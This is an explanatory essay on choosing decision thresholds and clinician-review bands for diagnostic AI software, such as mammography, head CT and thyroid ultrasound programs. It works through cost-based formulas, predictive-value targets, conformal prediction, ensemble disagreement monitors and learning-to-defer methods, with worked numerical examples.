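In the two Youden studies, researchers chose the cut-offs on the same mammograms they used to measure accuracy, which, according to Ciurescu and colleagues, inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Each study had only about 100 cancers. In a sample that small, some cut-offs look good by luck, perhaps because several cancers happen to score just above them, and the rule favours those cut-offs. They will usually perform worse on new patients, whose scores will have a different pattern. Researchers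 can avoid this by fixing the cut-off in advance or choosing it on one group of patients and testing it on another.

Choosing a cut-off and measuring its accuracy on the same cases is a bigger problem in smaller samples. Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, used the Youden index to choose cut-offs for Lunit's breast cancer program on 194 mammograms with suspicious findings, and measured accuracy on the same mammograms. The best cut-off was 63 out of 100 overall but 19 for the findings that had worried radiologists least, a group with only 17 cancers.

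They also suggest an overall cut-off of 35 for users who care more about sensitivity. By their figures, lowering the cut-off from the "optimal" 63 to 35 would find about 7 more of the 88 cancers and add about 18 false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer 35.

One advantage of a vendor's default threshold is that nobody tuned it to the test data, but the vendor may have chosen it for different patients and machines. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British screening programme where the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3 percent of women for further examination. Local adjustment reduced this to 13.0 percent. A software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled the recall rate, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

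Clinics with few staff often set the threshold by how many patients they can follow up, as the Manila tuberculosis programme partly did. Wynants and colleagues accept that long waiting lists can justify a higher threshold, because false alarms then delay care for people who need it, and that delay is part of H. The clinic should still work out how much harm the limit causes. If a hospital had to use ADNEX with a threshold of 20 percent instead of 6, it would avoid about 112 unnecessary operations per 1,000 women but miss about 20 more cancers. If each missed cancer is as bad as 16 unnecessary operations, missing those 20 is as bad as 320 unnecessary operations, which is more than the 112 avoided, and the hospital has a good argument for more staff.

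### Should the threshold depend on the patient?

H and B depend partly on how much a patient minds each outcome, so two patients with the same scan can have different thresholds. The philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that diagnostic software should therefore not impose one built-in threshold on everyone. Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad each kind of error is, which no one can do from data on images and diagnoses alone. Patients disagree about this, so a programmer who sets one threshold is deciding for all of them. Stanford HAI, the AI institute where Creel was a fellow, notes that AI systems do not always take patients' preferences into account.

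Birch and his co-authors recommend two alternatives, and in both the patient fills in a questionnaire about risk. It might ask whether she would rather risk surgical complications for a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. In the first alternative, the software calculates a probability from the scan alone, and the doctor combines it with her answers. In the second, the software combines the probability with her answers and makes a recommendation that the doctor can reject. Jha and Plutynski also ran a small survey of patients, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where they work. Most respondents worried that they would not learn how uncertain the AI was and that it might ignore their values.

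Patients' values can change the threshold a lot. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, weight the harm of treatment by how bad the patient considers it compared with the harm of the disease. If the threshold is 10 percent for a patient who minds both equally, it is 20 percent for one who minds the treatment's harm twice as much. The threshold exactly doubles because, in their model, sick patients suffer the treatment's harm too. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with school-age children who wants to find any lethal cancer early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. For a prostate biopsy, they consider a risk threshold above 20 percent unreasonable and one below 2 or 3 percent a stretch.

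Still, a patient's values affect the recommendation only if her probability lies between the lowest and highest thresholds that reasonable people would choose. In the ADNEX data, about 632 of 1,000 women have a probability of at least 6 percent, and about 499 have at least 20 percent. If women's own thresholds all lay between 6 and 20 percent, their preferences could change the recommendation for about 13 percent of them. The rest would get the same recommendation whichever threshold in that range they chose.

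### The case for one standard threshold

A screening programme has good reasons to use the same threshold for everyone. Two women with the same probability of cancer get the same offer, whichever doctor reads the scan and however well each woman understands a questionnaire. The programme can also predict how many women it will recall and hire staff accordingly. If recalls suddenly triple, as they did in the British programme, staff know something has gone wrong, whereas with individual thresholds part of the increase might come from a change in women's preferences.

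These arguments have limits. The British case also shows that the same cut-off on a raw score can lead to very different treatment on different machines, so equal treatment requires the same probability threshold, which may mean different cut-offs. A programme can solve the audit problem by recording each woman's score and threshold separately. Ciurescu and colleagues already recommend monitoring the distribution of scores, which would reveal a faulty machine within weeks whatever thresholds patients choose. The staffing argument is also weaker than it looks, because a programme could learn how patients' preferences usually vary and plan for that.

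A standard threshold can also be wrong wherever it is used. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) accept that memorable round numbers make care consistent and easier to deliver. But in intensive-care records, they found that the risk of death rose with creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, up to 3.5 mg/dL and then fell. Two common severity scores have a cut-off at that value. They suspect that doctors treat patients above it more aggressively and that some patients below it would benefit from the same care. The records can't prove this, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Expert committees also disagree about where to set thresholds. Wynants and colleagues note that American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment in 2013 and that a later national task force raised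 it.

Birch and his co-authors concede that a questionnaire's wording can sway the answers and that many patients do not know what overdiagnosis is. Some patients have no preference or prefer not to give one, so the software needs a sensible default threshold anyway. The remaining disagreement is about when a patient should be able to choose a different one.

Whether to use a standard threshold or the patient's own should probably depend on the next step. Recalling a woman for another image does fairly little harm, and most women have not discussed the result with a doctor yet, so a standard threshold seems reasonable. A biopsy or an operation can do more harm, and the doctor talks with the patient beforehand anyway. The doctor can then use the patient's own threshold with little extra work, if the software shows the probability.

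Developers should not choose the threshold alone, since they don't know the local harms, staffing or machines. They can supply calibrated probabilities and, as Wynants and colleagues recommend, results for several thresholds. The screening programme can then set the default threshold with its clinicians and patients, and recheck it whenever the software or equipment changes. For a trial across several regions, Ciurescu and colleagues want every site to use the same software and a single threshold, fixed centrally in advance, because differences in either could be mistaken for differences between regions. Either way, the programme should publish how many false alarms it considers as bad as one missed case, so that patients can decide whether they agree.

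## How are the two edges of a review band set?

Sending a case to a clinician takes time and money and delays the result. Each edge of the review band should therefore be the probability at which sending the case for review has the same expected loss as giving the definite result that applies beyond that edge.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should "reject" a case instead of classifying it. Chow's model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates, assigns one penalty to errors and another to rejections. The system should reject a case when the expected penalty for classifying it is higher than the penalty for rejecting it. Chow treated all errors as equally bad, so the band is symmetrical around 50 percent. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for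 an error, the system should reject every case with a predicted probability between 10 and 90 percent.

### A reviewer who is always right

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the formulas for unequal costs. Let C(miss) and C(false alarm) be the costs of the two errors (B and H in the single-threshold formula), and let r be the cost of one review. Suppose for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. For a patient with probability p, a clear negative has an expected cost of p × C(miss), a clear positive costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and a review costs r. Review is the cheapest of the three when

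r / C(miss) < p < 1 − r / C(false alarm)

If a miss is assigned a loss of 90, a false alarm 10 and a review 2, the band runs from 2 / 90, or 2.2 percent, to 1 − 2 / 10, or 80 percent. Among 1,000 patients at 2.2 percent, about 22 have the disease, so sending everyone home gives a total loss of 22 × 90, or about 2,000, the same as reviewing everyone. Among 1,000 patients at 80 percent, acting on everyone causes 200 false alarms, and their total loss of 2,000 also equals that of reviewing everyone.

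As the review cost r rises, the band narrows from both sides. When r reaches 9, the edges meet at 10 percent, the single threshold for these costs, and above that value of r no case is worth reviewing. In general, the edges meet when r equals C(miss) × C(false alarm) / (C(miss) + C(false alarm)).

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, and these are part of what a review costs. Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent at every score. A sick patient who goes to review now has a 10 percent chance of being missed, which adds 0.1 × 90, or 9, to the expected cost. A healthy one has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, which adds 1. The expected cost of a review becomes

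2 + 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 3 + 8p

The cost of review equals the cost of a clear negative, 90p, when p is 3 / 82, or 3.7 percent. It equals the cost of a clear positive, 10 × (1 − p), when p is 7 / 18, or 38.9 percent.

A patient at 50.1 percent is well inside the first band but is a clear positive under the second. Acting on 1,000 such patients without review costs 4,990, because 499 of them are healthy. Reviewing them costs 7,008: 2,000 for the reviews, 4,509 for the roughly 50 sick patients the reviewer misses, and 499 for the reviewer's false alarms.

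Even a free review would be pointless for this patient. A finding of no disease would divide the odds of disease by nine, lowering the probability from 50.1 percent to just over 10 percent. That is still above the single threshold, so the clinic should act whatever the reviewer concludes. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* applies this reasoning to laboratory tests and other diagnostic procedures, which are worth doing only if their results could change the treatment.

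The general formulas are

lower edge = [r + (1 − specificity) × C(false alarm)] / [sensitivity × C(miss) + (1 − specificity) × C(false alarm)]

upper edge = [specificity × C(false alarm) − r] / [specificity × C(false alarm) + (1 − sensitivity) × C(miss)]

When r is zero, the edges match those that *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives for a test that costs nothing. The table shows the bands for several reviewers when a miss is weighted 90 and a false alarm 10.

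| Reviewer's sensitivity | Reviewer's specificity | Cost of a review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2.2 to 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 5 | 5.6 to 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 2 | 3.3 to 70.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 2 | 3.7 to 38.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 5 | 7.3 to 22.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 2 | 4.1 to 25.9% |

The upper edge moves much more than the lower one. Many patients near the upper edge are sick, so a reviewer who misses disease does a lot of harm there. Every band in the table contains the single threshold of 10 percent, as would the band for any reviewer worth consulting. The band need not contain 50 percent.

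Bands inferred from doctors' own decisions can also be lopsided. De Rooij and colleagues report a South African study in which clinicians chose whether to test, treat or do neither for hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. The researchers inferred the clinicians' treatment thresholds from these choices and combined them with the accuracy of Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid molecular test. For a stable outpatient, the test was worth doing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 6.2 and 96 percent. For an unstable inpatient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the range was 0.08 to 23 percent. So at a probability of 50.1 percent, the stable outpatient should have the test first, while the unstable inpatient should start treatment immediately.

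A reviewer is unlikely to be equally accurate at every score, since an image that misleads the software may mislead a radiologist too. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this affects a system that clears low-scoring mammograms and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The combination ranks patients better when the software and radiologist agree more closely about which cancers look suspicious, because the cancers the software clears are then more likely to be ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. It ranks patients worse when the two agree more closely about healthy women, because the software then clears fewer of the women the radiologist would have recalled unnecessarily. Both effects reverse for a system that calls high scores positive without a radiologist.

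A clinic should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy separately near each edge and use those figures in the formulas. It also needs calibrated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes separate thresholds for each class and tests them on remote-sensing images.

### Bands from 40 to 60 percent

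Some developers skip these calculations and flag scores around 50 percent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images*, trained a neural network to sort thyroid nodules into benign ones, cancers that had not spread and cancers that had. They suggest the system flag scores "between 0.4 and 0.6" for special attention and perhaps more imaging. They give the range only as an example, without costs, calibration results or a count of the cases it would contain.

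If the reviewer is always right, setting the lower edge at 40 percent implies that a review is 40 percent as bad as a missed cancer, and setting the upper edge at 60 percent implies that it is 40 percent as bad as a false alarm. Missing a cancer would then be no worse than a false alarm, and only two and a half times as bad as asking a radiologist to take another look. With a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, a review would still have to be 30 percent as bad as a missed cancer, and few doctors would accept either figure.

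With costs of 90, 10 and 2 and the 90 percent reviewer, the correct band ends at 38.9 percent, so a band from 40 to 60 percent would exclude every patient who should be reviewed. A patient at 35 percent would get a negative result, at an expected cost of 31.5, compared with 5.8 for a review.

The range is also harder to apply when there are three classes. Suppose the model gives a nodule a 4 percent probability of being benign, 48 percent of being a cancer that has not spread and 48 percent of being one that has. The range would flag this nodule, which is right for the question of spread, but the total probability of cancer is 96 percent. Another nodule might get 38, 32 and 30 percent for the same three classes. Taken literally, the range would not flag it, although this prediction is less certain than the first.

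The rule would be dangerous if it decided which patients a radiologist sees. It does less harm as a prompt for a radiologist who examines every nodule anyway, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues intend. A band around 50 percent can be right when the two errors are about equally bad, but even then its width should be based on the cost and accuracy of the reviews.

### Choosing the predictive values first

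The cost of a review is hard to put a number on. Hu notes that the costs of errors may be known from the application, while those of rejections generally are not. A second method avoids the question by starting from how reliable each definite result has to be. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, call their version SA-ROC, for "safety-aware receiver operating characteristic". It works as follows:

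1. The clinic collects local cases with known diagnoses and sorts them by score.
2. Clinicians choose a minimum positive predictive value for clear positives and a minimum negative predictive value for clear negatives.
3. For every score in the data, the software calculates what share of the cases at or above it have the disease. The upper cut-off is the lowest score at which this share meets the first target.
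4. The software also calculates what share of the cases below each score are healthy. The lower cut-off is the highest score at which this share meets the second target.
5. Everything in between goes to a clinician.

In an invented example, a calibrated model scores 1,000 patients, and the targets are a positive predictive value of 90 percent and a negative predictive value of 98 percent.

| Probability output | Patients | With the disease | Result |
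|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | Clear negative |
| 4% | 250 | 10 | Clear negative |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | Review |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | Review |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | Review |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | Clear positive |
| 95% | 60 | 57 | Clear positive |

The 750 clear negatives include 15 sick patients, so 98 percent of these results are right. Adding the patients with a predicted probability of 10 percent would lower this to 97.2 percent. Of the 80 clear positives, 72 are right, or 90 percent, and adding the patients at 60 percent would lower this to 80 percent. The remaining 170 patients fall in the review band, so coverage, the share of patients who get a clear result, is 83 percent.

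### SA-ROC on mammograms

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two commercial breast cancer programs cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, using 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first program ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.882. But when the researchers set both targets to 100 percent, the first program could clear only 167 women and the second 290, a difference of 123 (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 150). With targets below 95 percent, the first program's review band shrank faster.

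The reversal can occur because a target of 100 percent allows no cancer to fall below the lower cut-off, so the lowest-scoring cancer in the sample sets the cut-off. The AUROC takes account of all the cancers and hardly changes if one gets an unusually low score. It is therefore a poor guide to how many patients a program can clear under a strict target, but the 167 and the 290 also each depend on very few women. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs for targets near 100 percent can be unstable for this reason.

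They also propose the Gray Zone Area as a measure of the review band's size. It multiplies the share of healthy patients who score above the lower cut-off by the share of sick patients who score below the upper one. Two simulated models, both with an AUROC of 0.960, had areas of 0.709 and 0.344 at the 100 percent target. A clinic planning its staffing needs the percentage of cases in the band, which the method also reports, because the Gray Zone Area is not a share of patients.

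The reviewer's accuracy at each edge affects where that edge should be set, and the mammograms show that this accuracy can vary. The radiologists who first read them were least accurate for the women whom the programs cleared most confidently, because they wrongly suspected cancer in many of these women. For the clear positives at the 100 percent target, the radiologists' accuracy was above 98 percent. If the reviewer in the cost example had a specificity of only 70 percent at low scores, the lower edge would rise from 3.7 to 6 percent.

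SA-ROC can also choose the cut-offs using values that the user assigns to each kind of correct result, each kind of error and each deferral. It searches for the pair with the highest total value. When Kim and colleagues treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy cleared nobody and sent all but the most certain positives to review. This method gives every deferral the same value, whether or not the patient is sick. That suits a reviewer who is always right, but the loss from deferring to the 90 percent reviewer, 3 + 8p, is much higher for sick patients.

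### Predictive-value targets for head scans

In 2024, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues tested a stricter procedure in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, using a model for detecting bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans. The error rate observed in a sample can make a cut-off look safer than it is, so they judge each cut-off by the upper end of a confidence interval for the true rate. If 5 of 100 positive results are wrong, for example, the observed rate is 5 percent, but the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval is about 10 percent. The upper cut-off passes only if every higher cut-off passes too. The guarantee on the error rate holds with high probability if the calibration cases are representative of future patients.

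The cut-offs were set using 3,000 scans from a set of 9,122, whose labels came from the original radiology reports. They were tested on the rest of that set and on 827 scans that a neuroradiologist with more than 30 years of experience had carefully relabelled. The table gives the results for a version of the model that used logistic regression, with a target positive predictive value of 90 percent.

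| Target for negative predictive value | Achieved, larger set | Sent to review, larger set | Achieved, relabelled set | Sent to review, relabelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.7% | 4.8% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
| 96% | 95.6% | 11.6% | 92.5% | 17.3% |
| 97% | 96.7% | 23.8% | 94.7% | 30.6% |

The positive predictive value met its target on both sets, at 91.4 and 97.9 percent. The negative predictive value fell slightly short on the larger set and well short on the relabelled one, where 10.7 percent of the clear negatives were wrong, against a target of at most 5 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues blame the calibration labels, which came from radiology reports that had missed some abnormalities. These omissions made negative results look more reliable than they were, and a confidence interval cannot correct for that.

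The table also shows how expensive strictness is. Raising the target from 95 to 97 percent multiplied the number of reviews in the larger set by five. (The abstract gives a review rate of 14 percent, which matches the table's figure for targets of 95 percent on both sides in the relabelled set.)

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared their procedure with a fixed band that a neuroradiologist had designed by hand. The fixed band classified a scan as positive if at least three slices had a probability of 90 percent or more, and as negative if at most one slice was above 60 percent. Its positive predictive value was 92 percent on the relabelled set but only 70 percent on the larger one, which is a good argument for resetting a band with local data. On the relabelled set, though, its negative predictive value was higher than the calibrated model's (94 percent versus 89.3 percent), but it required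 about twice as many reviews.

### What a predictive-value target leaves out

A predictive value is an average over everyone in a band. In the invented example, 98 percent of the clear negatives are healthy, but patients with a 4 percent risk have twice the band's average risk and four times the risk of those at 1 percent. A clear positive is right 90 percent of the time, but only 75 percent of the time for the patients closest to the edge. A large group of very safe patients can keep the average risk low enough for the band to include riskier ones, and the label doesn't show the difference, as with the "low-risk" women in the ADNEX data.

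The cost method is based instead on the patients at the edge. With costs of 90, 10 and 2 and the 90 percent reviewer, it would mean reviewing everyone at 4 and 10 percent and acting on everyone at 40 percent or above.

| | Predictive-value targets | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear negatives | 750 | 500 |
| Reviews | 170 | 330 |
| Clear positives | 80 | 170 |
| Missed disease, including the reviewer's misses | 20.2 | 6.8 |
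| False alarms, including the reviewer's | 19.8 | 85.2 |
| Total cost | 2,356 | 2,124 |

The targets produce fewer reviews and far fewer false alarms, but three times as many missed cases. Someone who chose 90 and 98 percent because they sounded safe might not have wanted that trade-off. Stricter targets might not fix this, because requiring a higher positive predictive value puts more patients in the review band, where the reviewer misses a tenth of the patients who have the disease.

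Predictive values change with prevalence, so a cut-off that meets its target in one population can miss it in another. In the sample that Kim and colleagues used, 40 percent of patients had cancer. An upper cut-off with a positive predictive value of 95 percent in that sample would have a value of only about 22 percent where 1 percent of patients have cancer, if the scores of sick and healthy patients stayed the same. The target for negative predictive value would become too easy to meet, since clearing everyone would achieve 99 percent. A clinic should therefore also limit the share of sick patients whom the program may clear.

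A higher positive predictive value for the whole workflow is weak evidence that screening has improved. According to *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), adding software that clears some mammograms always raises this value if the software is better than guessing, while the negative predictive value can rise or fall.

### How many cases a strict target needs

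Suppose a clinic fixes its lower cut-off in advance and then checks a sample of n clear negatives. If a share e of such results is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − e)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, the clinic needs to find no errors in at least 299 cases, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 5 percent.

| Target predictive value | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
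|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These numbers are minimums, and they count only patients in the band. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, a sample of 299 has only a 22 percent chance of containing no errors, so a clinic with an acceptable cut-off would usually fail the test and need a larger sample. Zhao and colleagues had 34 patients in their test set, 10 of them with benign nodules. Ten correct results out of ten would still be compatible with an error rate of 26 percent.

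A clinic that picks the cut-off from the same data needs a different calculation. In the mammography sample, each program's lower cut-off lay below the scores of all 400 cancers, but up to about 0.75 percent of future cancers could score below it (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval). In 1,000 women like those in the sample, the second program would then miss 3 cancers among the roughly 290 women it clears, or about 1 percent. The data therefore support a negative predictive value of about 99 percent for that program, below the target of 100.

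The upper cut-off can need far more data, because clear positives are scarce when the disease is rare. If 1 percent of patients are sick and half of those sick patients score above the cut-off, a clinic needs data from about 11,800 patients to get the 59 error-free positives that a 95 percent target requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that either cut-off can be used without the other. A small clinic could set only the lower one and have a clinician check everyone who scores above it.

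## Is closeness to a threshold the right reason to call a clinician?

With a review band, clinicians see only patients whose probability falls in the middle. A model can give an extreme probability to a patient unlike any in its training data, and no clinician then reviews the case. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) developed five models to predict chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in India. All five ranked the Indian test patients perfectly. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 24 percent of whom had the disease, their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, little or no better than guessing.

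The models overestimated the Boston patients' risk by 68 to 76 percentage points on average, giving them an average probability above 90 percent. A band ending at 80 percent would probably have labelled most of these patients "clear positive", and nothing in the scores indicated the error. The test was harsh, because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from the Indian data.

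### Disagreement among models

One alternative is to train several networks for the same task and call a clinician when their probabilities differ. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tried this on 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, 3,574 of them malignant. Their system suggests whether to take a biopsy with a fine needle:

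1. Five networks of the same design learn from the same images, each starting from different random values. The researchers then recalibrate each network.
2. For a new image, the system averages the five probabilities and measures how much they disagree.
3. If the disagreement exceeds a limit, the image goes to a radiologist, whatever the average is. The researchers set the limit so that 80 percent of a separate set of images would pass.
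4. An image that passes gets a "no biopsy" suggestion if its average probability is below a lower cut-off and a biopsy recommendation if it reaches an upper one. Images between the cut-offs also go to a radiologist.

The measure of disagreement is called mutual information. It uses entropy, H, which is highest when a probability is 50 percent and zero when it is 0 or 100 percent:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

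mutual information = H(average of the five probabilities) − average of the five H values

If all five networks give 50 percent, both terms are 0.693 and the mutual information is zero. The image passes step 3, and only the cut-offs in step 4 send it to a radiologist. If the networks give 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the mutual information is 0.010, which is close to the limit Sadib and colleagues set. Their limit varied from 0.007 to 0.011 over five rounds of testing.

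The cut-offs in step 4 came from predictive-value targets of 98 percent for "no biopsy" and 95 percent for biopsy. The table shows the results for images not used to train the networks.

| Result | Images | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 443 (8.9%) | 14 | 429 |
| Radiologist review | 1,557 (31.1%) | 708 | 849 |
| Biopsy recommended | 3,000 (60.0%) | 2,852 | 148 |

Coverage was 69 percent. The biopsy recommendations were wrong 4.9 percent of the time, which meets the target. The "no biopsy" suggestions were wrong 3.2 percent of the time, which is above the 2 percent limit. The researchers chose the cut-offs for each round from only 400 images, and the lower cut-off ranged from 1 to 38 percent across rounds. The sample also contained far more cancer than most clinics see. Sadib and colleagues calculate that if 5 percent of nodules were malignant, only 29 percent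 of the biopsy recommendations would be right.

They then applied a version trained on the same collection to 614 images from a different collection, without adjusting it. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. With the limit that 80 percent of the original images would pass, the share sent to review doubled to 63 percent. The model suggested "no biopsy" for only six images, all benign, and recommended biopsy for 221, of which 83 (38 percent) showed benign nodules.

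With a stricter limit, which half the original images would pass, only 21 percent of the new ones passed. The share sent for review rose to 84 percent, and 22 of the 94 biopsy recommendations were still wrong. Disagreement therefore rose on unfamiliar images and held back many doubtful results, but the recommendations that got through were much less reliable than before.

### A monitor for a closed product

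Many commercial programs report only "positive" or "negative", so a hospital can't tell whether a case's probability is close to the threshold. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor they built at Stanford for one such program, which checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain and is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. They trained five networks of their own on 18,370 public scans and counted how many agreed with the program on each new scan.

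If all five agree with the program's result, the monitor signals that the radiologist can have more confidence in the program. It signals less confidence if at most two agree with a positive result, or if none agrees with a negative one. The radiologist should then read the scan as usual, without relying on the program. In all other cases, the monitor signals no change in confidence.

| Agreement with the program | Scans | Program wrong |
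|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree | 1,617 | 138 (8.5%) |
| At least one disagrees | 1,302 | 454 (34.9%) |

Disagreement is clearly informative here. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the monitor missed the program's errors in only 4 percent of cases, but that figure is a share of all scans. The 138 unanimous errors are 23 percent of the program's 592 errors. By the researchers' counts, the program missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages in the sample, and all five networks also missed 117 of those 532, mostly very faint ones. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that unanimous errors could give radiologists false confidence.

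They also compare the monitor's benefits with its false alarms, assuming that radiologists correct every error it flags. For positive results, the gains in accuracy exceeded the false alarms at every prevalence they tried. When 5 percent of patients had a haemorrhage, alerts on negative results raised accuracy by only 0.4 percent, while 1.4 percent of cases were false alarms, so they conclude that these alerts are not worth it.

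This conclusion seems too pessimistic. The figures amount to roughly three or four unnecessary reviews for each missed haemorrhage found, which most doctors would probably accept. A better reason for caution is that the monitor may not work equally well for all patients. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report differences in performance by gender, age and race, which they attribute to the training data.

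### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses for each patient, and a clinic can send the patient to a clinician whenever the set contains more than one. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the three steps of the usual version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a clinic has a model that distinguishes pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither. The clinic has 99 patients with known diagnoses for calibration and wants the sets to contain the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time.

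1. For each of the 99 patients, the clinic subtracts the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis from 1. A pneumonia patient to whom the model gave an 80 percent probability of pneumonia gets a score of 0.20.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.70.
3. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be 0.70 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30 percent.

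| New patient | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Neither | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia |
| B | 48% | 40% | 12% | Pneumonia or tuberculosis |
| C | 34% | 33% | 33% | All three |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, and when it is, the set contains her diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

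The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested the method on photographs of seven skin conditions. The prediction sets met the target overall, but they included the right answer less often than promised for melanoma and more often for ordinary moles. A clinic can calibrate each disease separately if it has enough confirmed cases of each.

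The guarantee also does not apply separately to the sets with one diagnosis, which are the ones a clinic would act on without review. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways for a test with two possible answers to reach 90 percent:

| | Right single answers | Wrong single answers | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful system | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Useless system | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Every definite result from the useless system is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore criticise studies that use single-answer sets to select reliable predictions, including *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022). They recommend methods that directly control the error rate among accepted cases, as the head-scan procedure in the previous section does.

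The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration samples a clinic might have drawn, which is a problem when samples are small. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a classifier of colon tissue many times with different samples. With 10 images per sample, 19 percent of the calibrations produced sets that contained the right answer less than 85 percent of the time. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared. A hospital normally calibrates only once, so an unlucky sample could leave it with sets that miss the right answer more often than expected.

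The guarantee does not hold when new patients differ from the calibration patients. In Eniolade's Boston test, the sets contained the right answer for only 21 to 25 percent of patients, against a target of 90 percent. Four of the five models gave a single answer for at least 80 percent of patients, so sending only the larger sets to a clinician would have flagged few of their patients. The fifth model gave 51 of the 97 patients an empty set, which happens when no diagnosis is probable enough to include. A clinic should also treat an empty set as a reason for review. Mehrtens and colleagues found a similar but milder failure on tissue slides from new hospitals, and recalibrating with 1,000 of the new images fixed it.

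### Learning when the clinician does better

The model's uncertainty about a case is a poor reason to call a clinician who would do no better. "Learning to defer" methods therefore use past cases to learn when the clinician is more likely to be right than the model. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, needs the model's score and the clinician's reading for each past case, along with whether the patient had the disease. It never uses the image itself.

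*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) explains CoDoC's rule for deferring to a clinician. At each score, CoDoC estimates how deferring would change the number of sick patients found and healthy patients cleared. It defers if the overall change is an improvement, given how much weight the user places on sensitivity and specificity.

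Suppose a model classifies every case scoring above 50 percent as positive, and a clinic considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Scores near 60% | Scores near 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients | 200 | 200 |
| With the disease | 40 | 160 |
| Sick patients the clinician missed | 4 | 16 |
| Healthy patients the clinician cleared | 136 | 34 |
| Harm added by deferring | 4 × 9 = 36 | 16 × 9 = 144 |
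| Harm avoided by deferring | 136 | 34 |
| Decision | Defer | Use the model's result |

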